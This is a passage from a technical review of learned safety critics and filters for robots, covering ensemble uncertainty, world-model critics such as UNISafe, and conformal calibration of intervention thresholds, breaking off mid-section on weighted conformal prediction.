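Kwon and colleagues also checked whether each score was at least as high as the immediate cost plus the discounted score of the next state, as it should be if the critic never underestimates from one step to the next. Switching from the mean to the maximum increased the share of steps that passed in three environments, for example from 79% to 90% for a simulated car. In the other two, the share fell slightly. The maximum raises the scores of both the current and next states, so it doesn't guarantee a safety margin between them.

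Caution hurt performance most on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The filter cut its cost from 1.84 to 0.35 but also cut its return from 253 to 154. In about a fifth of its decisions, none of the sampled actions fitted the remaining budget, and sampling 16 candidates instead of one hardly changed this. HalfCheetah also had the largest errors in predicting the next state, which Kwon and colleagues consider a plausible reason for the excess caution.

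The maximum didn't protect agents that ran for much longer than in training, either. On one navigation task, the average cost rose from 1.7 in the 20th episode to 11.5 in the 100th.

### Disagreement as a training penalty

BCPPO uses disagreement only while the policy learns, then discards the critics. Its penalty comes from a formula that the mathematician Louis Bachelier published in 1900 to price options. The formula gives the average amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a chosen level. Hou and colleagues set that level about 1.8 standard deviations above the critics' mean, which reduces the formula to

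$$R(s,a)=0.0145\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where σ is the critics' standard deviation. For all its history, the penalty is a small constant times the spread. Training multiplies it by another 0.15, adds it to the estimated cost and applies the usual price λ. When λ is zero, because the average cost is within its limit, disagreement has no effect. This was the case in about 86% of policy updates overall and in 99.9% of those for a simulated four-legged robot, Ant.

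In five simulated tasks, none of six other methods achieved both a higher average return and a lower worst-case cost than BCPPO. But the ablations, which used shorter training and five runs per version, suggest that the penalty contributed little to this result. The table shows the highest cost per step among 20 test episodes, averaged over the runs, with the return in brackets.

| Version | Button task | Push task | Hopping robot |
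|---|---|---|---|
| Full BCPPO | 0.414 (16.3) | 0.515 (0.15) | 0.007 (851) |
| No disagreement penalty | 0.356 (15.1) | 0.550 (0.80) | 0.009 (534) |
| Disagreement as a reward bonus | 0.541 (14.3) | 0.843 (0.07) | 0.007 (354) |

The penalty made the worst cases slightly worse in the button task and slightly better in the push task, where it also removed most of the return. The runs varied too much for any of these differences to be reliable. Stopping the controller that sets λ from building up error while λ is at its limit reduced the worst-case cost in all three tasks. In the push task, larger ensembles lowered the average worst-case cost from 1.28 with one critic to 0.67 with three and about 0.52 with five, but ten critics did about the same as five.

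Hou and colleagues also compared single policy updates with and without the penalty. The penalty tended to make actions with high disagreement less likely, but only one of the two statistical tests they had chosen in advance confirmed this. The costs were artificial, with a small cost for large movements and a spike when the sensor readings became large, so the results provide little evidence about physical accidents.

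### Intervene, penalise or collect data?

The best evidence supports using uncertainty alongside predicted risk to decide when to intervene. In the SEVI experiment, adding uncertainty to this decision roughly halved unsafe events on a real robot, with the same fallback policy. Intervention also addresses the specific action whose risk is uncertain, before the robot carries it out. But this approach needs a well-chosen threshold and a fallback policy that works in unfamiliar states, and it can't help when the critics are wrong but their estimated uncertainty is low.

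The evidence for a training penalty is mixed. Removing the disagreement margin from CAL clearly increased violations, while removing BCPPO's penalty had no consistent effect. CAL adds its margin to the estimated cost before comparing it with the limit, so disagreement can increase the Lagrange multiplier λ. In BCPPO, disagreement never changes λ and has no effect when λ is zero. An engineer who wants a penalty should probably let disagreement affect λ, as CAL does. A penalty may be the only option if the deployed robot lacks the computing power to run several critics.

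Guiding data collection is the most natural use of epistemic uncertainty, because more data reduces it. The estimate can also be less accurate than in other uses, because an engineer only needs to rank situations by uncertainty, and a false alarm wastes one trial instead of interrupting the robot's work. BCPPO's critics could provide such a ranking to some extent, since they often disagreed more about the removed data.

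Seeking out uncertainty without a safeguard is risky. The reward bonus in the table drew the policy towards actions on which the critics' estimates differed, and worst-case costs rose in both navigation tasks. RACER used a more careful method for its off-road car, starting with a narrow range of actions and widening it only when the critics predicted with low uncertainty that actions near the current limit were safe. The car ended up more than 10% faster, with less than half as many failures during training, although these figures reflect the whole system and not only its use of uncertainty. SOOPER offers similar protection by permitting an uncertain action only while a known policy can still keep the total cost within its limit.

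None of these experiments uses the same ensemble for all three purposes, so the comparison is indirect. An engineer can combine the three by letting the filter reject uncertain actions during normal work, logging each rejection, and later trying the most frequently rejected actions in simulation or at low force under supervision. This also addresses the loop of refused actions, because the critic eventually learns which refusals were mistaken.

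## Critics trained inside a learned model of the world

An engineer can try out rejected actions in simulation only if a simulator exists, and no reliable one exists for sweets sliding out of an open bag or a wooden tower starting to lean. A *world model*, a network that learns from recordings what follows each action, can replace the simulator. The critic then trains on *imagined* runs, which are sequences of the model's predictions. Training still requires some recorded failures, but the robot doesn't have to cause new ones while the critic learns.

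Predicting whole camera images is difficult, so the model's encoder first compresses the images into a list of numbers called the *latent state* z. A second network then predicts the next latent state from z and an action.

### How the parts learn

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* applies this method to a robot arm that must not spill an open bag of Skittles. The recordings contain 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one. Training has four steps.

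1. The world model learns to predict the next latent state from all the recordings.
2. People label the images that show spilled sweets. A classifier then learns a margin l(z), which is positive for safe latent states and negative for failed ones.
3. The safety value function learns from imagined runs, using its usual backup, V(z) = min{l(z), max V(ẑ′)}. Here ẑ′ is the model's prediction of the next latent state.
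4. The fallback policy learns to choose the action with the highest predicted value.

Each imagined run starts from a recorded observation. The runs are short because long chains of predictions drift away from realistic states. In the paper's car experiment, the limit was 25 steps. At run time, the model predicts one step ahead for each proposed action, and the fallback policy takes over if the predicted state's value is too low.

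The value function gives earlier warning than the classifier. In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one unsafe run, the classifier flagged the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while the value function turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the LatentSafe filter reduced the share of runs in which a block toppled from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. On the real robot, it reduced the number of runs with a spill by 64% for a task policy that had learned a bad grip, but something still spilled in about a quarter of the runs.

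### How an optimistic prediction reaches the critic

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings of a simulated car that never entered one of the two forbidden regions. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, its predictions showed the car disappearing from the region and reappearing somewhere safe.

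Suppose the car is just outside the region with a margin of 0.2, and every action takes it inside, where the true value is −0.5. The correct target is min{0.2, −0.5} = −0.5. If the model instead moves the car to a place with a value of 0.3, the target is min{0.2, 0.3} = 0.2, so the critic learns that the original state is safe even though the car can't avoid entering the region. The classifier is still correct, because the place where the model puts the car is safe.

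Taking the maximum over actions selects for the model's optimistic errors, just as it does for the critic's own. If ten actions all lead to failure and the model has an independent 5% chance of predicting a safe result for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one looks safe, in which case the fallback policy will choose it.

A pessimistic error has an effect only if it hides the best escape. This happened in the Skittles paper's car experiment when the world model was trained only on driving straight and turning left. The critic then classed states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

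More imagined training can't correct a model's optimistic error, because the same model generates every run. In each run the car jumps to safety, and the critic's score settles closer to 0.2. Comparing the critic's scores with their training targets doesn't reveal the error either. Cao and Bansal explain that a small difference may only mean that the critic is consistent with an incorrect model. Correcting the model requires real recordings from the places where it is wrong.

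### UNISafe treats unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks alongside the world model. Each network predicts a probability distribution pₖ for the next latent state. The epistemic uncertainty is

$$u=H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}p_k\Bigr)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}H(p_k)$$

where K is the number of networks and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, u is zero, because they agree that the outcome is random. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, u is large.

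The ensemble judges the step from one state to the next, including the action. Judging only the predicted state would miss the jumping car, since it lands in a familiar place. UNISafe then replaces the classifier's margin with

$$\min\left\{\,l(z),\;\kappa\,(\epsilon-u)\,\right\}$$

where κ is a positive scale factor and ε is a cutoff that Seo and colleagues set from held-out recordings, so that most ordinary predictions fall below it. A prediction with u above ε has a negative margin and counts as a failure. If κ is 1 and the jump exceeds the cutoff by 0.4, the target in the example becomes −0.4 instead of 0.2. The backup also carries this warning to earlier states, so the fallback policy learns to turn away before it reaches unfamiliar territory.

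If even the fallback action's uncertainty is above the cutoff, the robot should halt and ask for help. In a demonstration with the block-stacking game Jenga, the robot kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the recordings. This rule is useful only where halting is safe.

### UNISafe's results

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car with 1,000 recordings that contained no failures. UNISafe's critic classified 5% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 44% for a version that measured only how familiar the predicted state was.

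In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert runs that stayed out of danger and a varying number of random runs, some of which failed. The table shows how balanced accuracy changed with the number of random runs.

| Random runs | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
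| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

The ensemble made no difference when the data contained enough real failures, which supports the view that it compensates for gaps in the recordings. The test also somewhat favoured UNISafe, because Seo and colleagues used the car's true position, which a real robot would usually not know. They used it to switch off the penalty outside the mapped area, where the car was safe but the model had no data.

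A harder simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Seo and colleagues used two task policies, one trained by trial and error and the other by imitation. They also changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. Each entry gives the share of runs that failed, then the share left unfinished.

| Task policy and blocks | No filter | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, original | 41%, 1% | 30%, 1% | 20%, 8% |
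| Imitation, original | 44%, 4% | 51%, 7% | 15%, 28% |
| Trial and error, changed | 52%, 0% | 49%, 0% | 22%, 14% |
| Imitation, changed | 58%, 25% | 62%, 20% | 31%, 31% |

UNISafe had the fewest failures in every row. The imitation policy was slightly less safe with LatentSafe than with no filter, which could happen if LatentSafe's fallback policy chose actions that were safe only in the world model. UNISafe's main drawback was that it left runs unfinished. With the trial-and-error policy and the original blocks, UNISafe took over in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for LatentSafe.

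Measuring uncertainty by the plain spread of the ensemble's average predictions led to slightly fewer failures in that setting (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished. Separating lack of knowledge from randomness therefore mainly reduced over-caution.

For a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues trained the system on 720 recordings, 90 of which were failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe, even though LatentSafe had the stricter threshold. Replaying only failures can't measure false alarms. The evidence that UNISafe allows careful moves comes from a demonstration with a human operator.

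Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that a world model can be wrong in familiar situations. Cao and Bansal later found that UNISafe failed to detect a change in a car's dynamics.

### When imagined runs drift back to familiar states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined whether ensemble disagreement tracks errors over a long imagined run. They used two versions of the recurrent world model that UNISafe also builds on, and trained each five times on four simulated tasks, such as running and hopping. For every trained model, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest uncertainty and the ten with the highest. They generated ten imagined runs of 50 steps from each state, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the imagined and simulated body positions.

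The error in predicted positions grew throughout the imagined runs, but the uncertainty didn't. It stayed low from familiar starting states, and from unfamiliar ones it started high but soon fell to the same low level. When the model received a new camera image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar states and improved from unfamiliar ones.

Berger and colleagues think the predictions drift towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well. Once an imagined run gets there, the networks' predictions agree, even though the real robot is in a different state. In two-dimensional maps of the latent states, runs from unfamiliar starts joined the common paths. These maps are qualitative evidence, which Berger and colleagues present as observations, not proof. A model that used direct body measurements instead of images became unstable in a similar test, and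 its uncertainty rose with its errors.

The imagined runs also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. The familiar regions probably contained mostly successful behaviour, because the data came from a policy that was learning to do well. Berger and colleagues didn't train a safety critic, but if a robot's recordings are mostly safe, its imagined runs may drift towards safe-looking states in the same way.

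UNISafe has some protection against this. Its value function keeps the worst margin along an imagined run, so a single step with uncertainty above the cutoff counts even if uncertainty falls afterwards. It also limits imagined runs to 20 or 30 steps, and at run time it checks one step from a fresh image. The greater danger is a run that starts in a familiar state and goes wrong gradually, because uncertainty never exceeds the cutoff at any step. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve this and that the world model has to change.

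### Hazards missing from the latent state

A critic can't react to a hazard that the latent state leaves out. Sometimes the hazard is visible but the encoder discards it, as with the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze. When they added safety labels to the world model's training, the filter distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one in only 10% of their pairs. With a separate encoder trained on the labels alone, it did so in 86%. If the cameras never recorded the hazard, no encoder can recover it.

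*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies such a case, in which a robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax must stay below 72°C, but a colour camera doesn't show its temperature. The robot's safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with an added infrared camera, but in only three with colour images alone.

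Ordinary accuracy barely showed the problem. A simple classifier that used the encoded colour images was right 87% of the time about whether the wax was too hot, but its balanced accuracy was 63%. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated I(Y;X)/H(Y), the fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label Y that an image X removes. It was 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared ones. An engineer can estimate this fraction before training a critic.

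A critic may learn to avoid visible signs of failure instead of the failure itself. In one simulation, a vehicle heated up on a hot plate, but its burn marks appeared in colour images only after it left. The fallback policy trained on colour images learned to stay on the plate, where the failure never became visible. A policy trained on both colour and infrared images drove off in time.

Kim and colleagues then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera at run time. The model apparently learned from the extra supervision that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the colour images didn't show how hot the wax was. The filter therefore intervened earlier than the one with the infrared camera, and at more variable temperatures. The trials didn't penalise this caution, and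 a rule that always lifted the pan immediately would have scored just as well.

In another experiment, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill once it happens but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. The colour-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials.

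An ensemble like UNISafe's would probably not flag this hazard. The images are familiar because half of the recordings used an empty bottle. The model can't detect the bottle's contents, so it treats their effect as random, and UNISafe deliberately excludes randomness from its uncertainty measure. More recordings from the same camera wouldn't help.

Kim and colleagues instead tightened the threshold on predicted spill probability, using 50 recorded spills to aim for a miss rate of about 12%. The robot then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle, whether or not it used the touch sensor. With an empty bottle, the colour-only filter allowed the harmless pouring motion in 18% of trials, almost the same share as with a full one. Adding the touch sensor raised the share for the empty bottle to 60%.

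## Setting the intervention threshold from calibration data

In theory, a filter with a safety value function should reject an action when the value falls to zero. With a learned critic, the threshold that works can be far from zero, as it was for Sue and colleagues' silicone limb. A threshold also doesn't carry over from one critic to another. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) trained five safety value functions for the same driving task, changing only the random starting weights. At the same error level, one needed a threshold of 0.87 and another 2.37.

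An engineer can instead measure a critic's errors on cases it hasn't trained on, and use them to set the threshold. *Conformal prediction* turns these errors into a margin that has a stated probability of covering the next error. The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, uses one part of the data for training and another for calibration.

### Turning past errors into a margin

Suppose a car's safety value function predicts how close, in metres, the car will come to a wall if the fallback policy takes over now. Negative values mean a crash. The procedure has five steps.

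1. Set aside states that the critic hasn't trained on, for example one state from each of 99 runs.
2. Let the fallback policy drive from each state, in simulation or on a test track, and record the smallest distance v that occurs.
3. Score each state by the critic's error towards false safety, max{0, V − v}, where V is the prediction. If the critic predicts 0.30 and the true distance is 0.10, the score is 0.20. If the car stays further away than predicted, the score is 0.
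4. Sort the n scores and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the chosen error level and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score.
5. Use that score, q, as a margin. The filter now rejects an action if the predicted value of the next state is q or less, instead of zero or less.

If the 95th smallest score is 0.12, the filter passes an action with a predicted distance of 0.15 and rejects one with 0.10.

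The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score at most 5% of the time. This holds however inaccurate the critic is, because a less accurate critic gets a larger margin.

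Small calibration sets limit how strict the error level can be. With 50 cases and a level of 1%, the formula requires the 51st smallest score, but there are only 50. No finite margin exists, so the filter would have to reject everything. A level of 1% needs at least 99 cases, and a level of 0.1% needs at least 999.

Even a large enough calibration set may happen to contain unusually small errors. The 5% error rate is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, so the rate with one particular set can be higher. If the cases are independent, the chance of drawing a misleading set is as follows.

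| Calibration cases | Score used for a 5% level | Chance that the true error rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest | 14% |
| 99 | 95th smallest | 2.5% |
| 999 | 950th smallest | less than one in a million |

The margin is smaller if it only has to guard against errors in which the critic overestimates safety. If the critic errs equally often and by equal amounts in both directions, a margin that covers 95% of errors in either direction is as large as one that guards against overestimates alone in 97.5% of cases.

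A critic that predicts the probability of harm needs a different calibration score, because each try ends in either harm or no harm. Suppose a perfect critic gives every action a danger of 0.10. Harm occurs in one case out of ten, and the apparent error in that case is 0.90. The margin for the 5% level would be 0.90, and adding it would raise every danger estimate to 1. The engineer can avoid this by averaging the outcomes of many tries from the same state, or by calibrating the threshold directly on the danger estimates of actions that led to harm.

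### What a 5% error level covers

With a margin of q, the filter rejects a dangerous action whenever the critic's error is no larger than q. A dangerous action has a negative true value, and the predicted value can't exceed it by more than q, so the prediction falls below the margin. If the error is larger than q, the action may pass. The 5% level limits how often such errors occur among all cases, but not where they occur.

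Suppose the car considers 10,000 actions, 500 of them dangerous. Two critics could both meet the 5% level in very different ways.

| Errors larger than the margin | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Among 9,500 harmless actions | 475 | 0 |
| Among 500 dangerous actions | 25 | 500 |
| Among all actions | 5% | 5% |
| Among dangerous actions | 5% | 100% |

Critic B could miss every hazard even though its average guarantee holds exactly. Real critics are likely to be somewhere in between, but the risk is realistic. Accidents are rare in training data, so critics tend to underestimate danger most where it is greatest. A policy that seeks out low predicted danger will also encounter these underestimates more often than a random sample would.

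The average can hide differences between states in the same way. If a tenth of the calibration states are in sharp bends, the error could exceed the margin in half of the bends and nowhere else.

The guarantee doesn't cover a whole run either. If each step of a 120-step run had an independent 5% chance of a larger error, 99.8% of runs would contain at least one. Errors in neighbouring steps usually occur together, so the true share may be much lower, but the single-step guarantee doesn't determine it. This correlation also means that an engineer shouldn't treat 120 steps from one run as 120 independent calibration cases.

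One solution is to score each run by its largest error. The 95th smallest of 99 scores gives a margin that covers every step in at least 95% of new runs, on average. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for errors in estimating a system's state. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, but complete runs must be exchangeable. The margin is usually larger than a margin for single steps, and each run supplies only one calibration case.

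### Calibrating on unsafe or safe cases only

To limit missed hazards directly, an engineer can calibrate the threshold using only cases that ended in harm. Kim and colleagues did this for the robot that tilts an opaque bottle, setting the threshold so that the critic would have missed about 12% of their 50 recorded spills. The threshold was 0.02 for the model with only a colour camera and 0.24 for the model that also had a touch sensor.

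Both filters then missed 14% of spills, which is consistent with the 12% target because the 95% confidence interval for 50 trials is 6% to 27%. The weaker model had to reject many more harmless pours to reach that rate. Calibrating on unsafe cases therefore sets the same limit on missed hazards for a poor critic as for a good one, but the poor critic raises more false alarms.

This limit applies to the share of dangerous actions that the filter allows, not the share of allowed actions that are dangerous. In Kim and colleagues' trials, the colour-only filter allowed 7 pours from full bottles and 9 from empty ones, so 44% of the pours it allowed caused a spill. With the touch sensor, 7 of 37 did, or 19%. If only one bottle in a hundred were full, both percentages would be below 1%. The limit is still an average, though only over unsafe cases, so the missed spills could all be of one kind.

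Calibrating on safe cases limits false alarms instead. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) takes the highest failure score in each successful run and sets a threshold that few successful runs would exceed. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses the lowest safety value in each generated sequence. With 99 safe calibration sequences and a 5% limit, its threshold is the strictest one that would interrupt no more than four of them. A poor critic then gets a laxer threshold and misses more hazards.

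An engineer who has both hazardous and safe cases can calculate one threshold that limits missed hazards and another that limits false alarms. If the first is stricter than the second, this critic can't be shown to meet both targets, and it needs better training or better sensors.

Which number the engineer calibrates also matters. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user shows the robot an image of a situation to avoid, and the system measures how similar the current state is to that image. The threshold comes from pairs of images that people labelled as similar, so the guarantee covers the recognition of such failures. But the filter applies the same threshold to a safety value function that predicts future similarity. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate this function and assume its errors are small.

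### One safety value function or five

Tabbara and colleagues tested split conformal prediction on a simulated car that overtakes a slower vehicle while another approaches in the opposite lane. The task policy holds the car's speed and lane position but ignores both other vehicles. For calibration, they took one state from each of 10,000 runs and simulated the fallback policy from that state to find the true safety value. They then calculated a separate margin for each of the five value functions. The table shows the results at an error level of 6%, with 50 test runs per filter.

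| Filter | Margin | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Value function 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Value function 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Value function 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Value function 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Value function 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five, choosing again at every step | – | 4% |
| All five, keeping one choice until the danger passes | – | 6% |

Every filter was safer than no filter, but the five value functions ranked in the same order by margin as by violations, with larger margins going with more violations. Some of these differences amount to a single run, so the perfect match may be partly luck. Still, it makes sense that a value function with large errors also has a poor fallback policy, since the two are learned together. A larger margin makes the filter hand over to that policy earlier, but it can't improve the policy.

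The ensemble performed close to its best member, although one member was much worse than the rest. It subtracts each function's margin from its prediction and lets the task policy continue if *any* of the five results is above zero. However, this rule favours estimates that exaggerate safety. If each function has a 6% chance of an error beyond its margin, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 30%, so the 6% guarantee doesn't hold for the ensemble. An ensemble of only the first two functions had violations in 12% of runs, which is worse than the first function alone.

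Tabbara and colleagues warn that exchangeability may fail even for a single function. They collected the calibration runs with a filter that intervened at zero, but the finished filter intervenes at the margin, so the margin itself changes which states the car visits. A stricter error level didn't consistently reduce violations in their tests. They suggest that early interventions put the fallback policy in states far from danger, where it had little training. The small number of test runs may also have contributed.

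They address this with a second calibration, counting violations over a fresh set of complete runs with the finished filter in place. This tests the whole system on the states it actually visits. For example, two violations in 50 runs would give 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 12%. The result applies only to that combination of task policy, filter and starting conditions, so a changed policy requires recalibration.

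### Verifying the claimed safe set

The same calculation can check a learned safety value function before anyone adds a task policy. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, start with the set of states whose predicted value is at least δ, which the function claims are safe. They draw N random states from this set, simulate the fallback policy from each, and count the k simulations that end in failure. If

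$$\Pr\left[\,\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\epsilon)\le k\,\right]\;\le\;\beta$$

then, with confidence 1 − β, no more than a share ε of the claimed safe set is unsafe. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N independent simulations if the unsafe share were exactly ε. When this probability is tiny, a share that large is implausible.

If none fail, 299 simulations are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the set is unsafe. One failure among 299 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Reducing β from 5% to 10⁻¹⁶ takes only about 12 times as many simulations, or 3,666 without a failure. With β this small, an engineer can also try many values of δ and keep the best one, because even a thousand attempts leave a negligible chance of a false result.

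Lin and Bansal applied the method to three simulated cars that must avoid each other. An earlier version, which accepted only sets in which no simulation failed, certified 99.999% safety for a set covering 56% of all states. Accepting some failures lowered the certified level to 99.974% and enlarged the set to 81% of states. This would be a good trade for most filters, because the larger set gives the task policy much more freedom.

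The certified level describes the volume of the set, not the time a robot spends in each part of it. A filter lets the task policy continue until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set. The unsafe states probably lie near that edge, so the robot would meet them more often than random sampling suggests. Drawing the test states from places the robot actually visits would give a more relevant figure. The method also depends on the simulator, since a state safe with simulated brakes may be unsafe with real ones.

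Lin and Bansal also enlarged the certified set by retraining the value function on simulated outcomes, giving errors that overstated safety a thousand times as much weight as errors that understated it. At a certified level of 99.99%, the safe set for a simulated rocket landing grew from 33.4% to 36.6% of states. When they added no-go zones beside the landing site, the original function had no certifiable safe set, but the retrained one had a set covering 19% of states.

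*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) used the same check to compare ways of training safety value functions. In one task, a drone had to avoid the ground and the ceiling, which was possible from 26.2% of states. A function trained only on the equations of motion classified a much larger set of states as safe, but none of that set could be certified at 99.9%. A function that also learned from approximate solutions found by trial simulations had a certified set of 24.6%. On a simulated race track, this second method certified 76% of states with a margin of only 0.12, while the equations-only function again had no certifiable set. These results show that the volume of the safe set after calibration is a useful measure of a critic's quality, whereas the volume before calibration can be very misleading.

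### Margins on a four-legged robot

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) calibrates a filter for a small four-legged robot. The filter's value function estimates safety from a laser scan of the surroundings, the robot's position and heading, and a limit on how far the robot's movements may deviate from its commands. Lin, Peng and Bansal could calculate the true values on a grid because the simplified dynamics have only three dimensions. They compared these values with the network's predictions at ten million points, then found how large a margin must be for the network's overestimates of safety to exceed it no more than a given fraction of the time.

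The last column follows from the geometry. In a corridor, the robot can never be further from the nearest wall than half the corridor's width. If the corridor is narrower than twice the margin, an accurate critic will therefore keep the filter active all the time, even if we ignore the robot's own width.

| Share of larger overestimates | Margin | Corridor width at which the filter is always active |
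|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 m | below 0.44 m |
| 1% | 0.49 m | below 0.98 m |
| 0.1% | 0.99 m | below 1.98 m |

Making the level ten times stricter roughly doubles the margin. Lin and colleagues chose 0.49 metres and tested the filter in simulated rooms with four random obstacles, running each version 100 times. A task policy that walks straight towards the goal collided in 80% of runs without a filter, 55% with the filter but no margin, and 8% with the margin. In successful runs, the margin reduced this policy's average speed from 1.32 to 1.04 metres per second. For a task policy that plans around obstacles, the corresponding collision rates were 28%, 9% and 0%.

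The margin clearly made the robot safer, but the 1% level didn't produce a 1% collision rate. That level applies to predictions at points from the validation data, while a run contains many steps and can also fail for other reasons. For example, the robot may slip more than its estimated limit allows, and the estimate takes time to adjust when the floor changes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to the real world because conditions there may differ from those in the validation data. Adaptive conformal inference is meant to address this by adjusting the margin based on errors observed during operation.

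In crowded indoor spaces with narrow corridors, they switched the margin off because it made the filter too cautious. They also ignored laser readings from outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot, since the training rooms had scattered obstacles and no walls. The robot got through, but it had no calibrated protection in surroundings unlike those it had trained on. If an engineer expects narrow passages, a more accurate critic is a better solution than a margin that someone will have to switch off.

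### Separating inference errors from filter errors

A uniform margin can also be more cautious than necessary when most failures have one identifiable cause. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a simulated car that meets a person crossing the road. The car infers from the person's movements whether they are walking or riding a Segway, and where they are heading. Its filter then guards only against movements that fit the likely answers. This makes it less cautious than a filter that guards against every possible movement, but if the inference is wrong, the person may move in a way the filter has ruled out.

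Hu first applied Lin and Bansal's method to the whole system. Of 20,000 simulated encounters, 438 were unsafe, and the method certified a safety level of 97.34%. The inference failed in 475 encounters, and 338 of those were unsafe. In the 19,525 encounters where the inference was right, 100 were unsafe, or about 0.5%. Raising the threshold on the safety value from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified level to 98.7%, but it made the filter stricter everywhere, even where the inference worked well.

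Hu's alternative leaves the threshold at 0.1 and adds a classifier that predicts, at the start of an encounter, whether the inference will remain correct. Hu trained the classifier on a million simulated starts. It was wrong about 0.92% of the time and rejected 4.67% of starts. Of 20,000 new encounters drawn from the starts it accepted, 107 ended in failure, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. This system rejected far fewer starts than a stricter threshold alone did at the same certified level.

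The inference was still wrong in 101 of the 107 remaining failures, so a better classifier or better inference should help more than a larger margin. The approach would do little for a system whose failures came mainly from the safety value function.

The certified level also applies to only one simulated person, whose policy had learned to deceive the car and cause collisions. Hu expects less aggressive people to be no more dangerous, which is plausible, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. The analysis assumes that the filter's actions don't change the distribution of encounters, although a real pedestrian may well walk differently when a car brakes. The 99.21% covers only the encounters that the classifier accepts. In the others, the car has to hand control to a human driver or use a more cautious filter, and the safety of the whole system depends on how well that fallback works.

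## Recalibrating when the policy changes

A threshold can lose its guarantee after a policy update even if the critic stays frozen. Suppose a car's critic makes errors larger than its margin in half of all sharp bends and nowhere else. Under the old policy, 10% of the calibration cases were in sharp bends, so the margin failed 5% of the time, as intended. A new policy takes a shorter route where 40% of the cases are in sharp bends, so the margin now fails 20% of the time. Each state and action is exactly as dangerous as before, so the critic's scores are not out of date. The guarantee is lost because split conformal prediction requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and they now come from a different mix.

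### A filter is also a policy change

Adding a filter changes the robot's behaviour even if the task policy stays the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a filter makes a safe system fail every time. A position x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the engineer's model, a command u moves x at speed u, but the real speed is −(1 + x)u, so the controls are reversed. The calibration policy always commands −0.3, which in reality increases x, so every run is safe. The model's speed is wrong by (2 + x) times the size of the command, and in 90% of two-second runs this error stays below 1.34.

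The engineer now uses 1.34 as the margin for a filter that should keep x above 0. With the paper's settings, the filter commands at least 1.34 − 0.5x. This pushes x down, although the model predicts it will push x up, and every run fails within 1.2 seconds. The filter's commands are much larger than −0.3, so the model's error is at least 2.5 from the start. The calibration runs contained only small commands and therefore only small errors.

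Reversed controls are an extreme case, but any calibrated filter has the same circular problem, because its margin is set from errors and also changes the behaviour that produces them.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the new policy takes the same actions as the old one but in different proportions, the engineer can keep the old calibration cases. *Weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, counts each case in proportion to how much likelier the new policy makes it:

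$$w_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i|s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i|s_i)}$$

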